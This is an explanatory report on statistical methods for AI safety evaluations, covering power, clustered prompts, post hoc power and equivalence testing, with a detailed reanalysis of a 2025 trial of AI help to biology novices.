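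The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend a significance cut-off of 0.005 for new claims about what AI enables people to do, because early studies set precedents and inform decisions about releasing models. The strict cut-off is also meant to address the many choices researchers still have about how to run and analyze a study, since each choice is another chance to find a significant result by luck. The guidelines allow a looser cut-off for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

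The guidelines also warn of the "winner's curse", in which small studies that reach significance tend to exaggerate the effect. With 520 prompts per model and a true fall from 1% to 0.5%, the observed fall would typically have to be about 0.9 points to reach significance, nearly twice the true fall. Researchers who planned their next study around that estimate would make the study too small. A stricter cut-off makes the exaggeration worse if the sample size stays the same, so the guidelines' cut-off makes sense only with the larger samples they also call for.

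The two standards cost about the same. The figures below are for a two-sided test of a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

| Cut-off | Power | Prompts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 4,670 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 7,732 |
| 0.005 | 80% | 7,922 |
| 0.005 | 95% | 11,793 |

A team that can run about 7,900 prompts per group can reduce its chance of missing a real effect from 20% to 5%, or its chance of a false alarm from 5% to 0.5%, but not both. The better choice depends on what happens after a false alarm. In an automated test, the team can easily rerun the suspicious category with fresh prompts, so a lenient first round followed by a strict second one seems best. A laboratory trial that took months is hard to repeat, and a false alarm could keep a useful model off the market or make people less likely to believe the next warning. Naming one primary outcome in advance helps in both cases, because a single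 test needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

The choice of effect size can matter more than either standard. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* measures uplift as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it, and gives a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. Suppose 5% of novices succeed at a task without AI. Detecting a rise to 25% with 95% power takes roughly 77 people per group, while detecting a rise to 10% takes about 715. With 77 per group, the study would have only about a 22% chance of detecting a doubling. Readers of a study that reports 95% power to detect a fivefold increase should therefore check whether a doubling would already be dangerous.

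### What counts as one trial

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, meaning that once the base rate is known, the result of one trial doesn't help predict the result of another. Test prompts often violate this assumption. Their writers may reword a small number of templates many times each, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others.

The usual correction is the design effect:

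design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of trials in a cluster, such as the versions of one template, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results in the same cluster. ρ is 0 when results within a cluster are no more alike than results from different clusters, and 1 when all results within a cluster are identical. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would provide as much information as the clustered trials.

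Suppose testers write 25 versions of each of 40 templates, for a total of 1,000 prompts, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the effective sample size is 1,000/3.4, or about 294. Writing 100 versions of each template would raise the total to 4,000 prompts but the effective sample size to only about 367. With 40 templates and this correlation, the effective sample size can never exceed 400, so the testers would need new templates to get past that limit.

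The required sample grows in proportion to the design effect. With ten versions per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the test needs about 6,990 prompts per group instead of 3,679. Kaur uses correlations of this size as illustrations, and test reports almost never include the actual values. Kaur also cautions that the design effect is an approximation and recommends statistically modeling the clustering itself in the final analysis.

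Correlation can help when it is between the groups instead of within them. Gringras put the same questions to each model with and without a scaffold, so differences in difficulty between questions largely cancel out. The 5.8-point minimum detectable effect was calculated without accounting for this, so it is somewhat too high.

Trials are harder to count in a red-teaming campaign, where a human expert attacks a model, studies each response and adjusts the next attempt. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 messages this way has run one trial. A second trial needs a different person or a fresh random seed, with nothing carried over from the first. Five campaigns of 100 messages each are therefore five trials, and counting them as 500 inflates the sample a hundredfold. A good campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts if it usually succeeds against unsafe models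 and rarely against safe ones.

The same rule applies to studies with human participants. In Reflection's study of virus planning, experts scored each plan against 14 indicators, but for a single participant those 14 indicators are not 14 independent trials.

An early model card, the document a company publishes to describe a model, shows how it can become unclear whether a test is counting prompts or responses. In July 2023, Anthropic reported on 328 harmful prompts it had kept out of Claude 2's training. As Kaur recounts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. Four out of 328 is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so it scored 1,640 responses but counted harmful cases by prompt.

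The rate per response matters more to users because they receive responses, but the card did not give enough information to calculate it. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, the four prompts could have produced 4 to 20 bad responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. The responses were also not independent. The card reported that about half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts went wrong. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 3 and the 1,640 responses would be worth about 547 independent ones. Anthropic could have prevented the confusion by publishing the number of bad responses to each prompt.

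Repeated runs of one prompt are still useful because they show how often a model fails on that prompt, while new prompts show how widely the problem extends. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch proposes that testers keep sampling the items whose results remain uncertain and stop on those whose estimates are precise or stable enough. This should save runs on common behaviors. For rare ones, testers would need to set the stopping rule carefully, because ten clean runs look equally stable whether an item's true failure rate is zero or 1%.

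### Official guidance on sample size

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that following the Code is optional, since companies can show compliance in other ways. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers only companies whose models pose systemic risk. These companies recognize that they will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

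Appendix 3 of that chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the results are sound for the test setting, external validity means that they carry over to other conditions, and reproducibility means that others can obtain the same results. Statistical power matters especially for reproducibility. If a test has a 23% chance of detecting a real halving of harm, a company that obtains a significant result should expect an exact repeat to fail to reach significance about three times in four. A company could therefore include a power calculation in its evidence that a result is reproducible.

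In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, in which software runs and grades the tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft treats the number of trials per test item as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty. The draft also distinguishes two sources of chance variation: a model may answer the same item differently each time, and a different selection of items would have given a different score.

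The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement. In a study of 14 models, they ran each task five times. They argue that two models with the same average score can differ greatly in reliability if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably. But as with Khurdi's agents, a few runs per task will usually miss a rare failure.

NIST has since examined generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), a family of statistical models that can represent both sources of variation. In its report AI 800-3, NIST applied them to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that the GLMMs often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

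*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses statistical power more directly. The network represents ten governments, including the EU, the UK and the US. Its guidance, which builds on AI 800-2, notes that the number of test items affects power and that evaluators can assess power with a power analysis. It advises them to choose numbers of items and trials that balance power against their budget. This is reasonable for comparing models' general abilities, where too few trials mostly make the ranking less precise. For a rare danger, the budget may cover only a small fraction of the trials required, and the evaluator then has to report what the study could not have detected.

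The network's guidance does not cover the studies where this problem is worst: red-teaming, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and studies of human uplift. NIST has begun to address uplift separately. On November 24, 2026, it requested public comment on a draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

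## Reinterpreting a non-significant result after the fact

A power calculation is only as accurate as the base rate researchers assume. If they guess too high, they get far fewer events than planned, and the result is hard to interpret.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large laboratory trial of whether AI models helped 153 people with little laboratory experience do biology tasks. The main comparison was not statistically significant. Readers could interpret this as no effect, a positive trend, or a sign that the study was too small to tell, and a later reanalysis suggested a modest benefit. The data support some of these interpretations much better than others.

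### A trial with nine events

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks. They had safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but nobody taught them any biology. The staff who assessed their work did not know who had used AI.

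Three of the tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) use low-risk materials to model the core steps of building a virus from a genetic sequence. The primary outcome was success at all three, which is the outcome closest to the danger because someone who fails at any one step can't make a virus.

Four of the 77 participants with AI succeeded at all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The p-value was 0.759. It is above 0.5 because the test was a one-sided test of whether the AI group did better, and that group did slightly worse.

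The table shows every task. The counts for single tasks follow from the published percentages.

| Outcome | Successes with AI | Successes without AI | Total events | Risk ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 63 | 59 | 122 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 53 | 42 | 95 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 | 14 | 26 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
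| Virus production | 14 | 9 | 23 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 8 | 5 | 13 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 9 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |

All six rows cover the same 153 people, but cell culture has about ten times as many events as the primary outcome, so its interval is much narrower.

The researchers used pilot simulations to choose the size of the trial. They expected many more successes than they saw, and their expectations were furthest off on two of the three core tasks.

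| Outcome | Planned, without AI | Planned, with AI | Observed, without AI | Observed, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the success rates had been 18.8% and 40.4%, about 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power. The researchers recruited enough people, but only nine succeeded at all three tasks, compared with the roughly 45 expected at those rates.

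### "No effect" and "a positive trend"

The confidence interval is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI raising it 2.6-fold, so it does not support the claim that AI had no effect. The counts are also so small that chance could have reversed the result. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the risk ratio would have been 1.18.

The trial does provide evidence against a very large effect. The interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points in favor of the internet group to 6.9 points in favor of the AI group, far short of the 21.6-point difference the planners had hoped to detect. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, says the result gives it some confidence that there was no large effect. That is fair as long as "large" doesn't include a doubling, which the trial doesn't rule out.

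Active Site also describes the results as suggesting a positive trend. The trend is not in the primary outcome, where the AI group did worse. It comes from the other outcomes. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and when Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into smaller steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. (Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17.)

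The 22 steps are far from independent. Someone has to start a task before requesting materials, and request materials before using them, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead at the later steps. The same people also did all the tasks. If the steps were independent coin tosses, a result of 21 or more would happen by chance about once in 180,000 tries. Four wins in five tasks is closer to the real amount of evidence, and five fair coins give at least four heads 19% of the time.

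To deal with the overlap between steps, Hong and colleagues recorded only the furthest step each participant reached in each task. They then used a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions, to estimate the probability that AI helped people get further. It was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This is moderate evidence that AI helped novices make progress, but much weaker evidence that it helped them finish, which they would have to do to make a virus.

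### Switching endpoints

Researchers who have too few events can look for another endpoint (an outcome used to compare the groups) or change which participants they count. Either change can produce a significant result, but that result may answer a different question.

The trial's main analysis included everyone assigned to a group. A supporting per-protocol analysis included only the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among them, 51 of 64 people with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 40 of 64 without it, and the p-value was 0.025, down from 0.059 in the main analysis.

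There are several reasons not to rely on this result:

- Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start. Attendance comes afterwards, and AI may affect who keeps coming. Both groups ended up with 64 regular attenders, which is reassuring, but they may not have been the same kinds of people.
- The test was one-sided. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05.
- Cell culture was one of four secondary outcomes, and the researchers did not correct for multiple tests. They argued that each task measures a distinct skill, so a correction would be too conservative. With a Bonferroni correction for four tests, the cut-off would be 0.0125.
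- The change made almost no difference to the primary outcome, where the risk ratio was 0.80 and the p-value 0.754.

Counting partial milestones is another way to get more events. Hong and colleagues defined a milestone for each task before the study, such as keeping cells alive through one round of growth instead of three. The AI group reached more milestones in cell culture, cloning and RNA quantification, but none of these differences was significant. In virus production, ten people in each group reached the milestone.

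That last milestone also shows how a partial outcome can mislead. Only 20 people reached it, while 23 succeeded at the full task, because the two were measured differently. People could therefore succeed at the full task without reaching the milestone.

The trial produced 20 p-values for the five tasks, the combined outcome and the milestones, half from all participants and half from regular attenders. One was below 0.05, which is about what chance alone would produce on average if AI made no difference. Most of the differences favor AI, so these results are not evidence against a small benefit, but the one significant p-value adds little to the case for it.

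The best evidence of a benefit in a single task may be speed in cell culture, where people in the AI group spent an average of about six fewer days without a success (p = 0.02). This average includes people who never succeeded, so it does not mean that successful participants finished six days sooner. The researchers also note that people worked on several tasks at once, which makes the figure a rough measure of overall efficiency.

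Researchers can still choose a common outcome such as cell culture as their primary endpoint in advance, but they need a reason to think it predicts the dangerous outcome. In this trial, 95 people succeeded at cell culture, and at most nine of them went on to complete all three core tasks.

### Why observed power adds nothing

Hong and colleagues say that their trial was underpowered because so few people completed the tasks. That is true, and it means the result can't rule out an effect of AI, but it doesn't show that a larger trial would have found one. If the true rates were the observed ones, 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it, a larger trial would be even less likely to find a significant benefit.

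Researchers sometimes try to interpret a null result by calculating "observed power". They assume that the true effect equals the one they observed, then calculate how likely a study of the same size would be to reach significance. If observed power is low, they blame the sample size for the null result, and if it is high, they take the result as evidence that there is no effect.

Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that this calculation is useless for interpreting a result. They had found articles recommending some form of power analysis after an experiment in 19 scientific journals. For any given test, observed power depends only on the p-value. In the simplest case, a one-sided test with a cut-off of 0.05, the formula is:

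observed power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − z)

Here z is the number of standard errors between the observed effect and zero, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The p-value is 1 − Φ(z), so anyone who knows the p-value can calculate z and then observed power. If p is 0.05, z is 1.645 and observed power is 50%. If p is larger, observed power is below 50%.

Applying this formula to the trial gives the following approximate figures.

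| Outcome | p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 0.059 | 47% |
| Virus production | 0.192 | 22% |
| RNA quantification | 0.290 | 14% |
| Molecular cloning | 0.752 | 1% |
| All three core tasks | 0.759 | 1% |

The observed power in the last column only restates the p-value in the column before it, so "the result was not significant, but observed power was just 1%" means the same as "the result was not significant, and p was 0.759". The University of Virginia Library's *Post Hoc Power Calculations Are Not Useful* makes the same point.

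Observed power can also rank the evidence backwards. Cell culture has the lowest p-value of the tasks, so it has the strongest evidence that AI helped. But the low p-value also gives it the highest observed power, so people who use observed power would treat its null result as the strongest evidence of no effect. Hoenig and Heisey call this the "power approach paradox".

### Power for a fixed effect

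After the trial, Hong and colleagues published a different kind of power calculation, which used the internet group's 6.6% success rate to estimate how likely the trial was to detect effects of chosen sizes. The power was about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3.

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the odds ratio compares the two groups' odds. If the base rate is 6.6%, an odds ratio of 2 means a success rate of 12.3% with AI, and an odds ratio of 3 means 17.4%.

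This calculation shows what the trial could have detected, given how hard the tasks turned out to be. It uses the observed base rate but not the observed difference between the groups, so it doesn't just restate the p-value. The result would have been the same whether the AI group had had no successes or 20.

The published figures are probably too high. They are close to what a standard large-sample approximation gives, but the trial used Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative with small counts. An exact calculation for that test gives about 24% and 59%. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result.

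The base rate is also uncertain because it comes from only five events. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 14%. Over that range, the power to detect an odds ratio of 2 varies from about 20% to 50%, using the large-sample approximation.

Hoenig and Heisey object to using this kind of power to interpret a result too. In one of their examples, the observed effect is 2, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, and the study had about 97% power to detect an effect of 4. The data are compatible with an effect of 4 because it is inside the confidence interval. Someone reasoning from power would nevertheless say that an effect of 4 is very unlikely, since the study would almost certainly have found it.

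The opposite mistake would be to infer from the biology trial's only moderate power that it could easily have missed an odds ratio of 3. The results are evidence against an effect that large. From a base rate of 6.6%, an odds ratio of 3 is a risk ratio of 2.65, just outside the interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The interval excludes it because the AI group did worse than the internet group, and a power calculation doesn't take that result into account.

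Some writers are less strict. vgherard (2024), in *“The Abuse of Power” by J. M. Hoenig and D. M. Heisey*, defends the detectable effect size as a decent rough guide to how uncertain a null result is, but agrees that a confidence interval is a better one. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) notes that objections to observed power do not apply to every power analysis done after data collection. The University of Texas at Austin's *Common Misteaks* says some retrospective calculations may be legitimate for planning a future study, but not for describing the power of the finished one.

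The figures from this trial are most useful for planning. At a base rate of 6.6%, a one-sided test needs about 315 people per group for 80% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Easier tasks or more time in the laboratory might also raise the number of successes.

### Partial pooling

Hong and colleagues also tried to get more information out of the data they had. After seeing the results, they fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. Across those tasks there were 279 successes, compared with nine for the primary outcome. The model used partial pooling, which lets the estimate for each task borrow information from the others. It works as follows:

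1. The model gives each task its own difficulty and its own AI effect.
2. It gives each participant a level of skill that affects their chances on every task, because someone who succeeds at one task is more likely to succeed at another.
3. It assumes that the five AI effects vary around a common average. It estimates both the average and the amount of variation from the data.
4. It moves each task's estimate toward the average. Estimates based on few events move furthest.
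5. It predicts which tasks each participant would complete with and without AI, and calculates risk ratios from these predictions.

A simplified formula shows what happens in the fourth step:

pooled estimate = w × (task's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (average of all tasks)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the task's own estimate, and τ (tau) is how much the true effects vary between tasks. If a task has little data, s is large and w is small, so the pooled estimate is mostly the average. If τ is zero, every task gets the same estimate (complete pooling). If τ is very large, the tasks' estimates barely affect one another.

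Molecular cloning, for example, had an odds ratio of 0.82 on its own, so AI appeared to make success less likely. The calculation uses natural logarithms, and the logarithm of 0.82 is −0.20, with a standard error of 0.43. If τ is 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the average over the five tasks is about 0.33, and w is also 0.33. The pooled estimate is then 0.33 × (−0.20) + 0.67 × 0.33, or about 0.16, which is an odds ratio of 1.17. AI now appears to help with cloning, although more people succeeded without it.

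The actual model estimated a risk ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, compared with 0.79 in the raw data. Pooling accounts for part of the change, and the rest comes from how the model calculates the combined outcome. The model is fitted to success and failure on each task, then predicts how often one person would succeed at all three. It doesn't use the nine complete successes as a separate result.

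The raw risk ratios for the three core tasks are 1.25, 0.85 and 1.54. If success at each task were independent of success at the others, the ratio for completing all three would be their product, about 1.6. But then only two or three people would have completed all three tasks, instead of nine. The same people tended to succeed repeatedly, which is why the model needs a term for skill. Slightly more of these people were in the internet group, which the model treats largely as chance.

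This may well be right, since a difference of one person is weak evidence. But the higher estimate depends on the assumption that AI's effect on one task is informative about its effect on another, and about three quarters of the successes were in micropipetting and cell culture, the two easiest tasks. The participants' conversations with the models give some reason to doubt that assumption. AI gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often made errors in cloning, where participants needed it to analyze genetic sequences and recommend materials.

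The data did not show whether pooling was appropriate. Hong and colleagues compared how well models predicted results left out of the fitting. The pooled model scored −309.0, very slightly better than the −310.8 of an otherwise similar model without pooling. The models gave broadly similar estimates for a typical task, but not for individual tasks.

Pooling also did little to lower the highest plausible effect, the figure that matters most for safety. The model's 95% credible interval for all three core tasks runs from 0.69 to 2.35, which means that, if the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in this range. The raw interval was 0.24 to 2.62, so pooling raised the lower end a great deal but reduced the upper end only slightly. The reanalysis makes it less likely that AI greatly reduced success, but AI could still have more than doubled it.

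People most often quote a different result, a risk ratio of 1.42 with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This is the model's prediction for a "typical" task of the same general kind, which nobody in the trial performed. It is not the risk ratio for completing all three core tasks. Its upper limit happens to match that of the raw primary result, but the two intervals come from different calculations about different outcomes.

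### What the researchers fixed in advance

A reanalysis is more convincing if the researchers chose it before they knew which group had done better. In a blinded trial, they can't know this until unblinding, when they learn who was in which group. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before participants began, and registered a more detailed analysis plan after the study had started but before unblinding.

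| Analysis | When the researchers chose it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, everyone included | Before the study | Risk ratio 0.79, p = 0.759 |
| Single tasks, everyone included | Before unblinding | None significant |
| Regular attenders only | Before unblinding, as a supporting analysis | Cell culture significant, p = 0.025 |
| Milestones | Before the study | None significant with everyone included |
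| Time to success | Before unblinding, as an exploratory analysis | Cell culture faster, p = 0.02 |
| Furthest step reached | Described as exploratory | 81% to 96% probability that AI helped |
| Pooled Bayesian model | After seeing the results | Risk ratio 1.32 for the core tasks, 1.42 for a typical task |

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change a plan. Hong and colleagues replaced their planned test, which relies on a large-sample approximation, with Fisher's exact test because there were so few successes. After the study ended, they also lowered the amount of virus that counted as success because the materials they supplied had made the original target unrealistic. They made both changes before unblinding, so they could not have chosen them to favor either group.

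The pooled model had no such protection. The paper openly describes it as post hoc, and its code is public. Its result is best treated as a reason to expect a modest benefit in the next trial, which could register the same model in advance.

### How others read the trial

The result surprised many experts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete all three core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% for the internet group and 40% for the AI group.

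Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and revisited their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change seems reasonable because the trial gave strong evidence against the 15-point benefit that the median forecasts implied, but could not rule out a smaller benefit and tested only some of the skills an attacker would need.

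One of the trial's authors drew a similar conclusion in a post for METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models. He thinks the risk in mid-2025 was somewhat lower than test scores had suggested, but warns that trials like this might underestimate what AI can do in practice. For example, 40% of the participants who had access to AI never uploaded an image, although a model could have used photos to help them find mistakes.

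Another study from the same month seems to contradict the trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with or without AI. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. They report that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

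One study tested whether people could answer questions about laboratory work on a computer, and the other tested whether they could do the work, which also requires steady hands and healthy cells. If AI had improved the odds of completing the three core laboratory tasks by the same factor as in the computer study, about 17 people in the AI group would have succeeded, instead of four. AI also gave novices no advantage on one computer-based task, a long virology problem for which everyone received the key research paper.

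*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) concludes from the two studies that AI is removing the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. It suggests testing novices who design an experiment with AI and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. This proposal is useful because the physical difficulties that stopped most participants would matter much less. However, the article describes the 1.4-fold estimate as an improvement in step-by-step progress, when the estimate is for completing a typical task.

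These results also depend on the models participants used. The trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and participants got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Even a careful reanalysis would therefore provide little evidence about how much the models of late 2026 would help.

### Earlier studies of biology uplift

Two studies from January 2024 show that people were reading null results in opposite ways well before this trial. Both tested whether AI helped people plan a biological attack, and neither involved laboratory work.

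In a study by the research institute RAND, 36 people made plans in small groups, with or without AI. The plans made with AI did not differ significantly from those made without it. Since each group produced one plan, there were fewer independent trials than people. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, criticized the study's conclusion that AI models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. The study had looked only at planning, so this conclusion went further than the results allowed.

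OpenAI tested 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students, each working alone. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale, and of the students' answers by 0.25. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes this as "at most a mild uplift" and as too small to be conclusive. Walsh thought this might be an overstatement too.

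None of OpenAI's results was significant, but the company still interpreted them to mean that GPT-4 may make experts better at finding information about biological threats, as quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that this interpretation was too cautious, because OpenAI's statistical methods understated the effect and a more ordinary test would have found a significant difference.

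## Testing whether a difference is small enough to ignore

A confidence interval shows which effects are compatible with the data, but not which of them are too small to matter. In an equivalence test, researchers first choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference, so a company that runs too few trials will usually fail to find one. An equivalence test assumes the difference is at least as large as the margin. The company can claim equivalence only if it has enough data to reject that assumption, and a small study rarely does.

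### Two one-sided tests

The usual method comes from drug regulation, where a company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that patients absorb about as much of it as of the original. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987), written at the US Food and Drug Administration, described how to test this. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) adapted the method for psychologists, who often wrote "no effect" when they had only a non-significant result.

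The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a margin, m, before seeing the data. Differences between −m and +m count as too small to matter.
2. Test whether the true difference is above −m, using a one-sided test with a cut-off of 0.05.
3. Test whether the true difference is below +m in the same way.
4. Conclude that the two things are equivalent only if both tests are significant.

A quicker way to get the same answer is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at its own end. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, since the true difference can't be beyond both limits at once.

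A failed test means that the researchers have not shown equivalence. The difference may still be smaller than the margin, and a larger study might show that it is.

Before this method became common, drug companies often used what Schuirmann calls the power approach. They declared two drugs equivalent if the difference was not significant and the study had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference as large as the margin. Schuirmann used an example to show the problem with this approach, in which the margin is 20 units and a study of 12 people observes a difference of 10.

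| Standard error | 90% confidence interval | Power approach | Two one-sided tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.9 to 20.9 | Equivalent | Equivalence not shown |
| 2 | 6.4 to 13.6 | Equivalence not shown | Equivalent |

Under the power approach, a study fails if it finds any significant difference. The imprecise study therefore passes, while the precise one fails because it shows that the difference is not zero, even though it also shows that the difference is well below 20.

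### A margin of two percentage points

Gringras also used equivalence tests to compare AI models with and without each of three kinds of scaffold. ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, multi-agent has a second copy of the model criticize the first answer, and map-reduce splits a question into parts that the model answers separately.

Gringras set the margin at 2 percentage points before collecting the data, as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. Gringras adds that the models differ from one another by more than 2 points on every benchmark. A 2-point difference is small by comparison, but it could still be harmful.

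A study that reports both a significance test and an equivalence test can have four outcomes, and this one produced all of them.

| Comparison with no scaffold | Change in safe answers, in points (90% interval) | Significant? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, social bias | −0.21 (−0.72 to +0.31) | No | Yes |
| ReAct, all four benchmarks | −0.8 (−1.19 to −0.30) | Yes | Yes |
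| Multi-agent, truthfulness | +4.13 (+3.20 to +5.12) | Yes | No |
| Map-reduce, sycophancy | +0.24 (−1.54 to +2.07) | No | No |

In the second row, ReAct lowered the share of safe answers by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.017 after correction for multiple tests), yet the whole interval is inside the margin. Both results are possible because, with about 15,000 answers per condition, the study could detect a very small drop. ReAct probably makes answers slightly less safe on these benchmarks, by an amount Gringras had decided in advance to ignore.

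In the last row, the study found neither a difference nor equivalence. A reader who saw only "not significant" could not tell this result from the one in the first row.

Gringras tested each of the three scaffolds on each of the four benchmarks, and 4 of these 12 comparisons showed equivalence. ReAct passed the equivalence test on social bias, truthfulness and sycophancy, and multi-agent passed it on a benchmark of when models should refuse. Gringras also listed margins of 1, 3 and 5 points as checks. Applying them to the published intervals gives 1, 5 and 6 equivalent comparisons, respectively.

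Equivalence on average can hide large changes on individual benchmarks. The multi-agent scaffold was equivalent to no scaffold across all four benchmarks combined, but it lowered the social bias score by 7.55 points and raised the truthfulness score by 4.13 points.

### When only harm matters

A model that becomes much safer fails an equivalence test, because the change is larger than the margin. This makes no sense for most safety decisions. A non-inferiority test sets no limit on improvement, so researchers only need to show that the new model is not worse than the old one by more than the margin.

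The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) defines "non-inferior safety" as showing that a treatment does not cause an unacceptably large increase in the risk of an adverse reaction. An AI company needs to show something similar about a new model.

By this standard, which considers only the lower end of each interval, 8 of Gringras's 12 comparisons pass instead of 4. The four additional comparisons had failed the equivalence test only because the scaffold might have improved safety by more than 2 points. One of them is map-reduce on sycophancy, where the average combines a large loss for Claude Opus 4.6 with a large gain for Llama 4. A developer who uses Opus would be wrong to rely on that passing result.

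The European Medicines Agency uses 95% intervals for both kinds of test, which reduces the chance of a false conclusion from Schuirmann's 5% to 2.5%. It also says that meeting the margin does not guarantee a favorable decision, since regulators consider all the evidence on benefits and risks.

It also warns that poor measurement, which usually makes it harder to show that one treatment is better than another, makes it easier to show that they are equivalent. This warning applies especially to AI testing. If an automated grader misses most harmful answers, for example, a dangerous model and a safe one will both appear to give very few, and the difference between them may fall within the margin.

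### Absolute and ratio margins

A margin in percentage points works badly for rare behavior. Suppose an old model gives harmful answers to 0.01% of dangerous requests and a new one to 1%. The rate has risen a hundredfold, but the difference is only 0.99 points. Testers who send 1,000 requests to each model might see 0 harmful answers from the old model and 10 from the new one. The 90% interval for the difference would be about 0.5 to 1.5 points, which is within a 2-point margin, so the new model would pass. Over a million dangerous requests, the new model would give about 10,000 harmful answers, compared with 100 from the old one.

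Gringras notes that a 2-point difference means something different when 98% of answers are safe than when 70% are. A drop from 98% to 96% doubles the number of unsafe answers, while a drop from 70% to 68% increases it by about a fifteenth.

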